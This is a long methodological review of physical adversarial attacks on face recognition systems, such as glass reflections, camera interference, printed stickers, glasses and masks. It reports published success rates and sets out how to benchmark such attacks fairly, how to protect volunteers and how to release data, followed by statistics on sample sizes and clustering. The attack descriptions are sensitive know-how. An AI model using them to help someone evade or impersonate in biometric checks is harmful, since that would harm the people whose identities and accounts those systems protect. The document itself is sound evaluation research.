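Recapture keeps the real camera and replaces only the person. Fitzsimmons and Czajka used it in October 2026 to build GhostFace, the dataset for their reflection attack. They used a laptop to display photographs of 100 people from an existing collection. A sheet of glass reflected a second face from a tablet, and a phone filmed the result. They kept every fifth frame, 8,482 in total. The videos include reflections of different strengths and some footage without an attack, so average results depend partly on how long each setting lasted.

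The researchers preferred recapture because it is easier to reproduce and organise than a study with human subjects. They argue that the results justify this choice, because most recognition models still matched the recaptured faces when there was no reflection. With thresholds set for a false match rate of 1%, three of the five models made no errors in this control. VGG-Face rejected 3.7% of the faces and MagFace, a model from 2021, rejected 14.8%.

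With the attack, the models matched only 26% to 57% of the frames to the person on the laptop. The reflection therefore hid the attacker much more often than it produced a match to the reflected person, which happened in at most 7.3% of frames.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka conclude that repeating their experiments with living people would not change their observations or main conclusions, but their evidence is not enough to support this. The control compared each recaptured picture with its digital original, so the expression, pose and lighting were identical. It shows that the screen and camera preserve enough detail for recognition, but not that a reflection changes the score of a live face by the same amount as that of a recaptured one. Neither this study nor their earlier one on electromagnetic interference tested live people.

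Another part of the study shows how recapture can complicate a comparison. The researchers tested four detectors of morphing, which means digitally blending photographs of two people. With false alarms limited to 3%, the detectors missed these shares of the images:

| Detector | Digital morphs | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40% | 16% |
| ConvNeXT | 0% | 20% |
| EfficientNet | 0% | 51% |
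| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 61% |

Two of the detectors missed more reflections than digital morphs, and the other two missed fewer. But only the reflections had gone through a screen and a second camera. Displaying the digital morphs on the laptop and photographing them too would separate the effect of the reflection from that of recapture.

### Recapture in the interference study

*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, which the same two researchers published in July 2026, used recapture to test an attack on the camera itself. They displayed photographs of 50 people on a laptop and filmed them with a phone, once normally and once with interference that produced coloured vertical lines. Each clip lasted eight seconds and had 240 frames.

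The set-up was meant to keep expression and presentation constant, produce the same visual noise in every test, and be easy for other laboratories to repeat. Both the normal and the attacked clips came from the same screen, so its artefacts could not affect only one of them.

The table shows how often each model failed to match two pictures of the same person, with thresholds set for a false match rate of 0.1%.

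| Model | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l | 0% | 0% |
| antelopev2 | 0% | 0% |
| VeriLook | 0% | 22% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100% |

The attack severely affected DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, and substantially affected VeriLook, a commercial product. It had no measurable effect on buffalo_l and antelopev2, two widely used open models, and only a slight effect on the other three.

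These rates are not directly comparable with those of an access system, because the researchers compared frames from the same clip with each other. An access system would compare an attacked frame with a clean reference image from another day. The test can miss some of the damage when the interference distorts every frame in the same way, because the frames may still match each other even though none would match the reference.

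The same problem weakens the paper's argument that the low error rates without interference make tests on people unnecessary. Those rates come from repeated frames of a single still picture, which are much easier to match than two photographs of a live person.

The study also counts an attack as successful on a person if it raises that person's error rate by any amount. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 56% to 58% of people for VGG-Face, SFace and GhostFaceNet. If the attack had no effect and the rates varied randomly, about half of the people would still show an increase. At a false match rate of 1%, GhostFaceNet's average error rate fell from 7.6% to 7.1% under attack, but the study reported a success rate of 54%.

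### What a flat screen leaves out

A screen can show the same face repeatedly, so a change in the score is more likely to come from the attack than from the person. How much realism the test loses by using a screen depends on where the attack acts.

Interference acts on the camera's electronics after the light from the face has arrived, so a screen is a reasonable substitute for a live face. A live face might still start with lower scores, which would make it easier to push below the threshold. A reflection acts between the face and the camera, so the shape, brightness and movement of the face matter more. Glasses, stickers and makeup act on the face itself and can't be put on a face shown on a screen. Researchers could display a photograph of someone wearing them, but they would then need a volunteer to pose for it.

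The loss of depth matters more at wider angles. If the tip of the nose is 2.5 cm in front of the cheeks, turning the head by 15 degrees shifts the nose by about 0.65 cm relative to the cheeks (2.5 × sin 15°), and part of one cheek may disappear from view. If a flat screen turns by the same angle, the picture becomes about 3% narrower, but the nose stays in the same place on the face. At 5 degrees, the nose on a real head shifts by only about 0.2 cm, so a screen is a better approximation for small movements.

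A flat screen also can't be used to test cameras that measure depth, because such a camera could reject the laptop before the attack made any difference. The GhostFace test included no structured-light hardware, which measures depth by projecting a pattern onto the face.

A face shown on a screen doesn't respond to room lighting as skin does, because the screen produces its own light. Moving a lamp to one side would darken a volunteer's opposite cheek, but on a screen it would mainly add glare. A screen also can't show how skin would reflect an infrared lamp or a projected pattern, so it is unsuitable for testing attacks that use them.

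This difference directly affects the GhostFace results. The researchers varied the attack's strength by dimming the face on the laptop, making the reflected face's display up to ten times as bright as the laptop's. A live attacker could darken their own face only by changing the light in the room or shading the face, which could also affect the camera's exposure.

The displayed faces also kept perfectly still. The researchers had aligned the two faces, but a live attacker who moved their head by 1 cm would disturb this alignment. The attack might then fail more often, or it might occasionally produce a better match. Finding out which effect is larger requires a test with movement.

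Model heads, such as those in the projector tests by Jiang and colleagues, can avoid some of these losses without volunteers. They have depth, hold still and can wear glasses. But they cannot change expression, and their surfaces may not reflect light like skin. A printed sticker may also bend differently on hard plastic than on a forehead.

Researchers could check how well recapture substitutes for live testing by running both on the same people. They would photograph each volunteer with and without the reflection, then display the reflection-free photograph on a screen and apply the same reflection to it. If the attack lowers a volunteer's score by 0.30 in person and by 0.28 on the screen, the screen is a good substitute for that person and condition. If the gap between the two drops varies widely from person to person, a large set of recaptured faces would precisely measure the attack's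 effect on screens but would not reliably predict its effect on live faces.

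## Putting competing attacks on equal terms

Two attacks can face the same volunteers, lamps and cameras and still compete unfairly, for example if one covers twice as much of the face. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for digital attacks, describes the usual pattern. Each new attack outperforms its predecessors, but in an experiment with its own settings and its own number of calls to the target model. Physical attacks differ in even more ways. A benchmark should make the following equal for all attacks, or report them as a budget beside the success rate:

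| What can differ | What to fix or report |
|---|---|
| Area and position | Share of the aligned face covered, and distance from the eyes |
| Knowledge of the target | Architecture, training data, weights and image processing |
| Queries | Number of queries, and whether each returns a score or only a decision |
| Computing effort | Model runs per pattern, including tuning |
| Victims | Pairs of attacker and victim, drawn before the test |
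| Printer and material | The same for everyone, or counted as part of the attack |
| Fitting | The same trained person for every attack |
| Attempts | Prints, fittings and photographs allowed per success |

### Area and position on the face

*On adversarial patches* (2019) reports that printed stickers generally worked better against ArcFace when they were larger and closer to the eyes. The simulations in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* show how much the choice of object can matter. They test both AdvHat's method and the paper's own, Face3DAdv, on a hat and a respirator. The table shows impersonation success for patterns designed on CosFace, with the head tilted up or down.

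| Method and object | CosFace | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvHat's method, hat | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| AdvHat's method, respirator | 75% | 20% | 16% |
| Face3DAdv, hat | 75% | 11% | 9% |
| Face3DAdv, respirator | 90% | 36% | 31% |

On ArcFace and FaceNet, the older method applied to a respirator beat the newer one applied to a hat. Researchers who tested their own method on a respirator and a rival method on a hat would therefore credit their method with an advantage that came from the object. The two objects differ in both area and position, so these figures do not show which matters more.

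Even when attacks cover equal areas, an unoptimised pattern can account for much of their success. Kaznacheev and colleagues digitally covered foreheads with a piece of another person's forehead. On LFW, this achieved dodging in 68% of pairs on FaceNet but only 6% on ArcFace. Their optimised patch reached 86% and 81%, so optimisation added 18 percentage points on FaceNet and 75 on ArcFace.

They also listed a rival sticker's 76% success on FaceNet, with no figure for ArcFace. Comparing attacks using borrowed numbers like this is risky. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) audited 13 digital methods for protecting photographs from face recognition. Two papers had tested the same method on the same dataset with the same nominal thresholds, but their results for one model differed by up to 23.7 points.

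A benchmark can use more than one budget. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents an open library for digital attacks with 15 ordinary recognition models, nine defended ones, two commercial services and shared attack code. For each ordinary model, it plots the success rate against the size of the change to the image. A physical benchmark could similarly test each attack at three or four sizes.

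A limit on area doesn't work well for projected light or makeup, which may cover the whole face lightly. *StyleAT* (2026) faced a similar problem with digital edits to facial appearance, and used a study of 181 people to limit the strength of the edits. Participants correctly verified about 85% of the original pairs, but only 33% and 47% of the pairs for two attacks at the strongest settings allowed. Until there is a common measure, a benchmark should rank projected light and makeup separately from stickers and glasses.

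### What the attacker knows

In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) varied the attacker's knowledge one component at a time. They trained five systems to identify 100 people and tested each on one new photograph per person. The attacker knew the system's architecture, its training data, both or neither, and replaced any missing part with a substitute. An attacker who did not know the architecture designed the attack pattern using a combination of the other four systems.

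The table shows dodging success on FaceNet for three wearable attacks, which the researchers added to the photographs digitally.

| Attack | Knows neither | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| Stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| Face mask | 30% | 42% | 83% | 100% |

The stickers came first when the attacker knew only the architecture, and last when the attacker knew neither component. With 100 photographs, the stickers' two-point lead over the glasses could easily be chance, but the drop from 92% to 1% is far too large for that. When the attacker knew both, every attack succeeded every time, so the test could not rank them.

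Across the five systems, knowing the architecture generally helped much more than knowing the training data. This may overstate the value of the architecture itself. Tong and colleagues started each system from a public pretrained model, so a substitute with the right architecture probably also started from the same weights. Even the attacker who knew neither the architecture nor the training data trained the substitute on other photographs of the same 100 people. A benchmark should therefore list exactly what each attacker has, because an attacker described as "black-box" or "zero knowledge" can still have a lot of information.

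Tong and colleagues also varied how many photographs shared one pattern. On a 50-layer ArcFace model, glasses and masks both succeeded in 99% of cases when the attacker made a pattern for each photograph. When 20 people had to share a pattern, success fell to 7% for glasses and 72% for masks. Personal and shared patterns therefore need separate rankings. Sharing a pattern also affects how much computation an attack needs. *Adversarial Camouflage* notes that one earlier makeup attack must be optimised from scratch for every user.

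### Queries and computing effort

Kaznacheev and colleagues give a budget of about 10,000 queries in one place and about 20,000 in another. At the free limit of 20 requests a minute that they cite for Microsoft's face service, those budgets would take about 8 and 17 hours. Their method needs four similarity scores to evaluate each candidate pattern, so a benchmark has to specify whether a query means one candidate or one comparison. They made no queries to FaceNet while designing the patch, so their FaceNet result belongs in a different class from their ArcFace result.

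White-box attackers need a limit on computing effort instead. *AttackBench* counts forward passes, which run the model on an image, and backward passes, which calculate how changing each pixel would affect the result. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes how the benchmark applies this limit to attacks on a common set of models and lets new attacks join the ranking.

A fair comparison has to count forward and backward passes as well as iterations. With the settings in the Face3DAdv paper, EOT makes 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes for each pattern. Face3DAdv makes about 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes, plus 300 steps to fit the face. Extra passes therefore probably do not explain why Face3DAdv beat EOT, although rendering adds computation.

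Running an attack for more steps can also make it less effective on models it wasn't optimized against. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) found that a momentum-based attack on image classifiers transferred best at an intermediate step. To compare attacks fairly, it stopped each attack on a given image at the step that had fooled the target model most often on all the other images. This uses the target's outputs, so a black-box benchmark should choose the stopping step on a separate model.

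### Victims, printing and fitting

In the PadvFace tests, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* gave each of the ten attackers a random victim from the group. Attackers 04 and 08 both imitated person 09, and their bare faces scored 0.12 against that person. With the sticker, attacker 04 scored 0.21 and attacker 08 scored 0.33. The victim seems to matter too, because attacker 09 scored 0.19 against person 01 and 0.33 against person 10, though these results come from different parts of the study.

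Both differences are larger than the average gap of 0.06 between PadvFace and AdvHat. The comparison was still fair in this respect, because both methods were tested on the same pairs. If each had been tested on a separately drawn set of victims, the result could have been due to chance. Attackers who choose their easiest victim are a realistic threat, but a benchmark should report results for them separately.

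In the same study, the researchers tested how much the printing process matters by making dodging stickers for three people, with and without a model of how the printer and camera change colours. Lower scores are better for the attacker.

| Test | Person 01 | Person 02 | Person 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare face | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Sticker made without colour model | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Sticker made with colour model | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

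The colour model lowered the score by 0.05 on average. For the same three people, PadvFace beat AdvHat by 0.07 in the main comparison. AdvHat had no colour model, so better printing could explain much of that gap. Differences in fabrication alone could change the ranking of two closely matched attacks.

But a test on three people is weak evidence. In the main comparison, PadvFace also used a more elaborate search, yet the same people scored 0.27, 0.33 and 0.20, slightly worse for the attacker than in the last row. Differences between sessions may therefore be almost as large as the effect of the colour model.

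A benchmark can give every team the same printer, material and measured colours, so that only the pattern differs, or it can let teams make their own objects and rank the finished products. Either way, the material limits the design. Tong and colleagues thought fine patterns could not be printed on coarse fabric, so they restricted their masks to a 16-by-8 grid of colours.

Researchers may also fit their own sticker more carefully than a rival's, because they know which edge must sit near the eyebrows. One trained person should fit every attack and control from written instructions, without knowing which method produced each one. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) tested how success changed when a patch was moved or rotated, which shows how much an attack depends on careful fitting.

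That study apparently ran physical tests only on attacks that had already succeeded digitally. If an attack succeeds digitally on 60% of people and physically on 70% of those, its physical success rate is 70% among the selected people but 42% among everyone, assuming it would have failed on the rest. Allowing several prints also raises the reported success rate. If each print independently has a 30% chance of working, at least one of five works 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5).

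### When the design conditions are also the test conditions

An attack has an advantage if its designers developed it under the same conditions used to test it, even if the match is in small details. Parlayıcı and colleagues changed how software shrinks an image, shifting the sampling points by half a pixel of the smaller image. This reduced the dodging success of MIM, the momentum-based attack, by 55.5 points on one model. An attack from the team's earlier work, which relies on coarser patterns, lost at most 3.5 points on any model. MIM had adapted to one particular way of shrinking the image as well as to the recognition models.

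Physical tests can have the same problem. PadvFace's 512 printed colours were photographed in the test room, under its normal light and at the test distance. The gain from the colour model might be smaller in another room.

Face3DAdv has a more direct advantage because it optimises its patterns in the same renderer used to score them, while the EOT and GenAP patterns were designed without that renderer. The table pairs EOT with the version of Face3DAdv that also changes pixels directly, and GenAP with the version that also uses a face generator. The figures show impersonation success on LFW faces with patterned glasses and the head tilted up or down.

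| Designed on | Tested on | EOT | Face3DAdv, pixels | GenAP | Face3DAdv, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | ArcFace | 87% | 94% | 86% | 94% |
| ArcFace | CosFace | 16% | 17% | 28% | 32% |
| ArcFace | FaceNet | 17% | 18% | 32% | 32% |
| CosFace | CosFace | 76% | 85% | 69% | 87% |
| CosFace | ArcFace | 22% | 23% | 29% | 40% |
| CosFace | FaceNet | 29% | 30% | 37% | 47% |

The pixel version led EOT by 8 to 9 points on the model used for the design, but by less than 2 points on the others. The generator version led GenAP by 10 to 11 points on other models when it was designed on CosFace, but by only 0 to 4 points when it was designed on ArcFace. Much of the advantage therefore depended on testing the same model used for the design. Every test took place in the same renderer, so the table cannot show how much of the remaining lead comes from the renderer.

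Preparing an attack for three-dimensional movement may improve it. In the physical check, Face3DAdv also beat GenAP on five volunteers, so its lead probably doesn't come only from the renderer. But the check does not show whether Face3DAdv would beat EOT or AdvHat on real people, or GenAP on models other than CosFace.

The benchmark should test attacks on some poses, lights, cameras, people and models that were not used to design them. These held-out conditions must differ substantially from the ones used in design. If designers use head angles of 4 and 6 degrees, testing at 5 degrees reveals little, so the benchmark should reserve a whole range of angles or a different lamp position. Testing with a second renderer would similarly show whether a pattern relies on the first one's errors.

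It is easy to test a shared pattern on people whose photographs weren't used to design it. For a personal pattern, the designers need photographs of the wearer, but they can choose the method's settings using other volunteers. The organisers should use new photographs for the test and limit how often a team can see its results. Otherwise, teams could gradually tune their attacks to the hidden conditions.

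### Which recognition models to attack

Studies still rely heavily on older models. In 2025, Kaznacheev and colleagues ran their physical test on only ArcFace and FaceNet, both from the 2010s, and they list this narrow choice as a limitation. Using these models makes it easier to compare new results with old ones, but the results are weak evidence of how well an attack works on current products.

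The choice of target model can also change the ranking. In another part of *FACESEC*, attackers with no knowledge of the target dodged recognition by VGGFace in 79% of cases with glasses and 67% with masks. Against FaceNet, they succeeded in 54% of cases with glasses and 62% with masks. Yang and colleagues found that digital attacks transferred well between models with similar architectures or similar training objectives. A benchmark whose target closely resembles one team's substitute model would favour that team.

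Parlayıcı and colleagues provide evidence that results on older models can understate how much a simplified test inflates an attack's success. When they replaced such a test with realistic face alignment, MIM lost 56% of its measured dodging success on four commonly used models and 90% to 98% on three modern models that none of the attackers had used as substitutes.

A reasonable set of models would include an old one for continuity, several recent ones with different architectures and training objectives, and at least one that the organisers keep secret. A commercial product would add realism, but its supplier may change it without notice. Old and new scores could then come from different versions, so the benchmark should record the test date and rerun all the attacks together.

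### Common rules in the IJCB 2025 challenge

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) that used hidden tests to rank defences rather than attacks. The organisers gave every team the same pictures from CelebA and LFW, with examples of ten attacks and the code for making them. They designed the attacks on an ArcFace model that was not among the models evaluated.

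The private test used four methods to make people unrecognisable, three of them new to the teams. One new method, which drew a grid of black lines over the face, defeated the winning recognition model in 71% of cases. A more sophisticated new attack, which calculated small changes to the pixels, did so in 14%. The organisers might have missed this weakness if they had used only attacks the teams already knew.

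In practice, the teams competed on less equal terms than the rules suggested. According to Tremoço and colleagues, teams trained their models only on the supplied data, but the winner used a FaceNet model pretrained on another large dataset. On unattacked faces, its equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal) was 4%, compared with 13% for the runner-up. The paper does not explain whether the rules allowed pretrained models.

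All the attacks were digital, so the challenge did not test printing, fitting or lighting. A physical version could separate public examples from hidden tests in the same way. Teams would submit pattern files, and the organisers would print the patterns, fit them to volunteers and photograph the volunteers.

### What to release, and what volunteers should agree to

A benchmark can publish its protocol, scoring code, lighting records and the score of every trial without giving anyone a usable attack object. Photographs are more useful because they let others test new recognition models, and Fitzsimmons and Czajka released their reflection images for this purpose. But a sharp photograph of a sticker may be enough to reprint it. The risk is greater if the pattern works for many wearers.

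Publishing only small images would not reliably stop people from copying the attack patterns, because some patterns are simple. The masks in *FACESEC* contained just 128 coloured cells. A safer option is to keep the attacked photographs on a server, where researchers submit a recognition model and receive only its scores. The organisers can give full images and pattern files to approved laboratories that need to check the work.

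Volunteers should decide separately whether researchers may photograph them, keep the images, send them to a commercial service, share them with other laboratories and print them in a paper. The Face3DAdv researchers obtained consent from their five volunteers and report encrypting the images. Embeddings need the same care as photographs, because software can use them to recognise the person.

Victims of impersonation need to consent too, even if they never wear an attack object. A successful object might work against their real accounts, so the organisers should destroy it after the test and keep its design file secure. The Face3DAdv check used a victim from LFW who had not volunteered for the experiment. Organisers can ask victims for consent if they recruit them from among the volunteers, as the PadvFace researchers did.

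Everyone should also know until when they can withdraw, because the organisers can delete images from their own server at any time but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

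## How many people and trials are needed

A benchmark can rank two attacks in the wrong order by chance, even if it tests both under identical rules. Some faces are easier to disguise than others, and a small group of volunteers may include too many easy faces or too many hard ones. Taking more photographs of the same volunteers does little to correct this.

PadvFace has about 210 images per person and sticker. At that rate, ten people provide about 2,100 images, many of them neighbouring frames from the same video. If the sticker sits slightly too high on someone's forehead, it probably sits too high in every frame.

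The general standard for biometric tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), gives more weight to the number of people than to the number of comparisons. Ten comparisons from each of 100 people provide less certainty than one from each of 1,000.

### The design effect

The loss of information depends on r, the correlation between two scores from the same person. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, define it as the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. Here each person is a cluster, so

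r = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people).

If all photographs of a person had the same score, r would be 1 and one photograph per person would be enough. Every photograph would count as an independent observation only if r were 0, which happens when scores differ as much between photographs of one person as between photographs of different people.

Suppose each score has variance σ². The sum of m scores from one person then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ². The first part comes from the scores themselves, and the second from the way they rise and fall together. Independent scores would have only the first part. Dividing the whole by the first part gives the design effect:

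design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

With 210 images per person and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 209 × 0.5 = 105.5. The 2,100 images from ten people therefore carry about as much information as 20 independent trials (2,100 / 105.5). The table shows this effective number of trials for ten people.

| Images per person | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 36 | 17 | 11 |
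| 10 | 53 | 18 | 11 |
| 35 | 80 | 19 | 11 |
| 210 | 96 | 20 | 11 |

With r = 0.5, ten images per person provide almost as much information as 210. The effective number cannot exceed the number of people divided by r, however many images the researchers take. The formula assumes the same number of images from each person. If the numbers differ, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends using the average when they vary little, or the largest as a cautious choice.

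A weak correlation can also matter when there are many images. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared language models on a test with about 859 questions per subject. For one pair of models, r was only about 0.036, but the design effect was 31.5.

None of the face attack studies discussed so far reports r, but PadvFace's detailed dodging results allow a rough estimate. They give average scores for three people, each in six combinations of expression and light. Treating these as six scores per person gives r = 0.44 for the basic version of the sticker. Three people are so few that the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.97, so 0.5 is plausible but so is almost anything else. (A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies.)

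It is still worth photographing each volunteer several times, because another photograph takes little extra time, while another volunteer has to be recruited. ISO/IEC notes that, for the same cost, several comparisons from each of fewer people often give a more precise result than single comparisons from slightly more people. Photographs from different days help more than extra frames from one video because they are less correlated.

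### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Biometrics researchers have names for people whom a system finds unusually easy or hard to recognise. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, defined four types of speaker in a test of voice recognition:

- Sheep are ordinary users, for whom the system works well.
- Goats are hard to recognise and cause a disproportionate share of missed matches.
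- Lambs are easy to imitate, so the system often mistakes other people for them.
- Wolves are good at imitating others, so the system often mistakes them for someone else.

A dodging attack would look strong if the test group had many "goats", people the system often fails to recognize even without an attack. An impersonation attack would look strong if the attackers included "wolves", who are easily mistaken for other people, or if the victims included "lambs", whom other people are easily mistaken for.

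The researchers found statistically significant differences of all three kinds. They ranked 39 speakers by how hard they were to recognise, and the hardest quarter accounted for 75% of the missed matches. That percentage is rough. The system missed only about 1% of matches and the analysis had 535 same-speaker trials, so the percentage is probably based on about five errors at most. The scores are stronger evidence, because they varied between speakers by more than chance would explain.

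Doddington and colleagues thought that speakers probably vary along a continuum rather than forming distinct classes. They also warned that some differences between speakers might come from the telephones they used. Similarly, if one volunteer's hair always covered the edge of the sticker in a face test, testers could mistake the hair's effect for a difference between faces.

In PadvFace's results, person 05 was the hardest to conceal with either sticker, although their bare-face score of 0.94 was not unusual. Person 08 scored higher, at 0.95, but was easier than average to conceal. Researchers therefore cannot reliably use bare-face scores to predict which volunteers will be hard to conceal.

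### A second look at PadvFace's dodging results

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* reports how well PadvFace and the older AdvHat concealed each of ten people. Every score is an average over frames with a neutral expression and normal light. A lower score means a stronger attack.

| Person | Bare face | AdvHat | PadvFace | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
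| 02 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 03 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 04 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 05 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 06 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 07 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 08 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 09 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

AdvHat's scores range from 0.28 to 0.60, a spread more than four times the average gap between the methods. If ten people had worn AdvHat and ten others had worn PadvFace, with the same scores, the 95% interval for the gap would run from −0.01 to 0.15. That includes zero, so the test would not have shown a clear difference.

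But the same ten people wore both stickers, so each person's AdvHat score can serve as the comparison for their PadvFace score. The ten gaps have a standard deviation of 0.048, about half that of the AdvHat scores. The 95% interval for the average gap is

0.07 ± 2.26 × 0.048 / √10,

or about 0.035 to 0.105. The factor 2.26 comes from the t-distribution, which allows for having estimated the standard deviation from only ten people. The paper's own paired test also found a significant difference, with p = 0.005 for both dodging and impersonation. The rounded scores in the table give about 0.001 for dodging and 0.005 for impersonation.

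Pairing helps because people who were hard to conceal with one sticker tended to be hard to conceal with the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the relation for language models answering the same questions, and it applies equally to attacks on the same people:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation).

The standard error (SE) is the typical chance error in an average. It is 0.029 for AdvHat and 0.026 for PadvFace, and the correlation is 0.86. Pairing reduces the standard error of the gap from 0.039 to 0.015. Separate groups would have needed about 67 people per sticker to reach the same precision.

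Person 05 accounts for much of this benefit. Without this person, the correlation falls to 0.46, and even the unpaired interval excludes zero. One unusual volunteer can therefore hide a real difference in an unpaired test, but distorts the comparison much less when they wear both attacks.

Converting the scores into successes would have weakened the evidence. At a threshold of 0.40, judged by average score, AdvHat conceals seven people and PadvFace nine. Only persons 02 and 04 have different outcomes with the two stickers, and a difference in two people could easily be due to chance. The most favourable threshold is 0.33, where five people have different outcomes, all in PadvFace's favour. If the methods were equally good, all five would favour the same method about 6% of the time. Ten people would therefore not have been enough to show a difference in success rates at the usual 5% level,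 whatever the threshold.

The interval of 0.035 to 0.105 covers chance differences between people, but not an error that affects everyone. The unexplained rise in three people's PadvFace scores between two parts of the paper may be an example. If researchers film one attack in one session and its rival in another, such an error shifts every person's gap between the two attacks, and recruiting more people does not remove it. When people try several systems in one visit, ISO/IEC recommends a random order for each person, and this would suit attacks too.

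### What three volunteers would have shown

Several studies of physical attacks had only three wearers. If the PadvFace researchers had tested only persons 04, 07 and 09, the three for whom they give detailed dodging results, the gaps would have been 0.17, 0.03 and 0.09. Their average, 0.10, is larger than the average for all ten people, but its 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.27.

The interval is so wide partly because the standard error is larger with three people. Three gaps also give a poor estimate of how much gaps vary, so the t-distribution factor is 4.30 instead of 2.26.

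There are 120 ways to choose three people from the ten. Only 24 of these groups would have produced a 95% interval that excludes zero, so four times out of five the researchers would have missed a difference that the full group shows clearly.

Small groups make comparisons between papers even less reliable. AdvHat would have averaged 0.30 if its three volunteers had been persons 01, 08 and 10, and PadvFace would have averaged 0.39 with persons 02, 03 and 05. AdvHat would then have appeared much better, although no one in the table had a lower score with AdvHat than with PadvFace.

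### Impersonation pairs that share a person

The average gap for impersonation is 0.06, again in PadvFace's favour. If the ten pairs of attacker and victim were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.02 to 0.10. But they aren't independent, because some attackers also served as victims in other pairs. Persons 03, 04 and 09 were each victims twice, while persons 05, 06 and 10 never were.

If a victim is a lamb, meaning easy to impersonate, both people who attack that victim benefit. PadvFace scored 0.35 and 0.41 against person 03, compared with 0.21 and 0.24 against person 04. The gap between the methods was also larger for person 03's attackers (0.09 for both) than for person 04's (0.04 and 0.03). But the gaps for person 09's attackers were 0.02 and 0.09, so the victim does not fully explain the size of the gap.

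Averaging the gaps for each victim before calculating the interval leaves seven values instead of ten and widens the interval to about 0.01 to 0.12. This is only a rough correction, because some people were victims in one pair and attackers in another. Person 01 imitated 02, who imitated 03, who imitated 04, who imitated 09, who imitated 01. The other five pairs all connect to this circle, directly or through another pair, so no pair is fully separate from the rest.

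The simplest remedy is to recruit victims separately. They only need to consent and be photographed, so adding ten victims takes much less work than adding ten attackers. Ten attackers and ten victims then form ten independent pairs.

This design cannot show whether a high score comes from the attacker, the victim or the particular combination. A crossed design can, because it pairs each attacker with several victims and each victim with several attackers. If there are A attackers, V victims and P pairs in a balanced design, the variance of the average gap is

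attacker variance / A + victim variance / V + combination variance / P.

Suppose each source contributes a standard deviation of 0.05, and every pair needs its own sticker.

| Design | Stickers per method | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attackers, 10 victims, one victim each | 10 | 0.027 |
| 5 attackers, 5 victims, all combinations | 25 | 0.033 |
| 10 attackers, 10 victims, two victims each | 20 | 0.025 |
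| 10 attackers, 10 victims, all combinations | 100 | 0.023 |

The second design uses more stickers than the first but is less precise because it has half as many people. Giving every attacker two victims is a sensible compromise because it can separate the three sources without requiring 100 stickers.

For ordinary face matching, *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) similarly recommends choosing pairs that share as few people as possible when computing time limits the number of different-person comparisons.

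### Intervals for success rates

An attack that works on every volunteer can still fail on many other people. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures among ten people is (1 − f)^10. This equals 5% when f is about 26%, so ten successes out of ten show only, with 95% confidence, that the attack fails on at most about 26% of people. With three volunteers the limit is 63%, and with thirty it is about 10%.

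Under ISO/IEC's Rule of 3, if n independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For ten people this gives 30%, which is slightly too high, but the approximation improves as n grows. Using 2,100 frames of those ten people as n would give 0.14%, which is far too optimistic.

The corridor test used a larger group, thirty volunteers. The fabric mask concealed 29 of them, which Zolfi and colleagues report as 96.66%. The exact 95% interval is about 83% to 99.9%, so the two decimal places greatly overstate the test's precision. No control mask concealed more than five people, and the interval for that count is about 6% to 35%. These intervals are so far apart that thirty people were more than enough to show the pattern's effect. They would not have been enough to distinguish the mask from another that worked on 90% of people. All thirty also walked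 along the same corridor in front of the same camera, and the interval doesn't cover how the result might change elsewhere.

When everyone provides several photographs, the interval has to allow for clustering. Suppose ten people each provide 20 photographs, and an attack succeeds in 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 19, 15, 5, 1 and 0 of them. The overall success rate is 140 out of 200, or 70%. Let a_i be the number of successes for person i, m the number of photographs per person, n the number of people and p the overall rate. ISO/IEC's formula for the variance of an error rate also works for this success rate:

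variance of p = [(a_1² + … + a_n²) / (m²n) − p²] / (n − 1).

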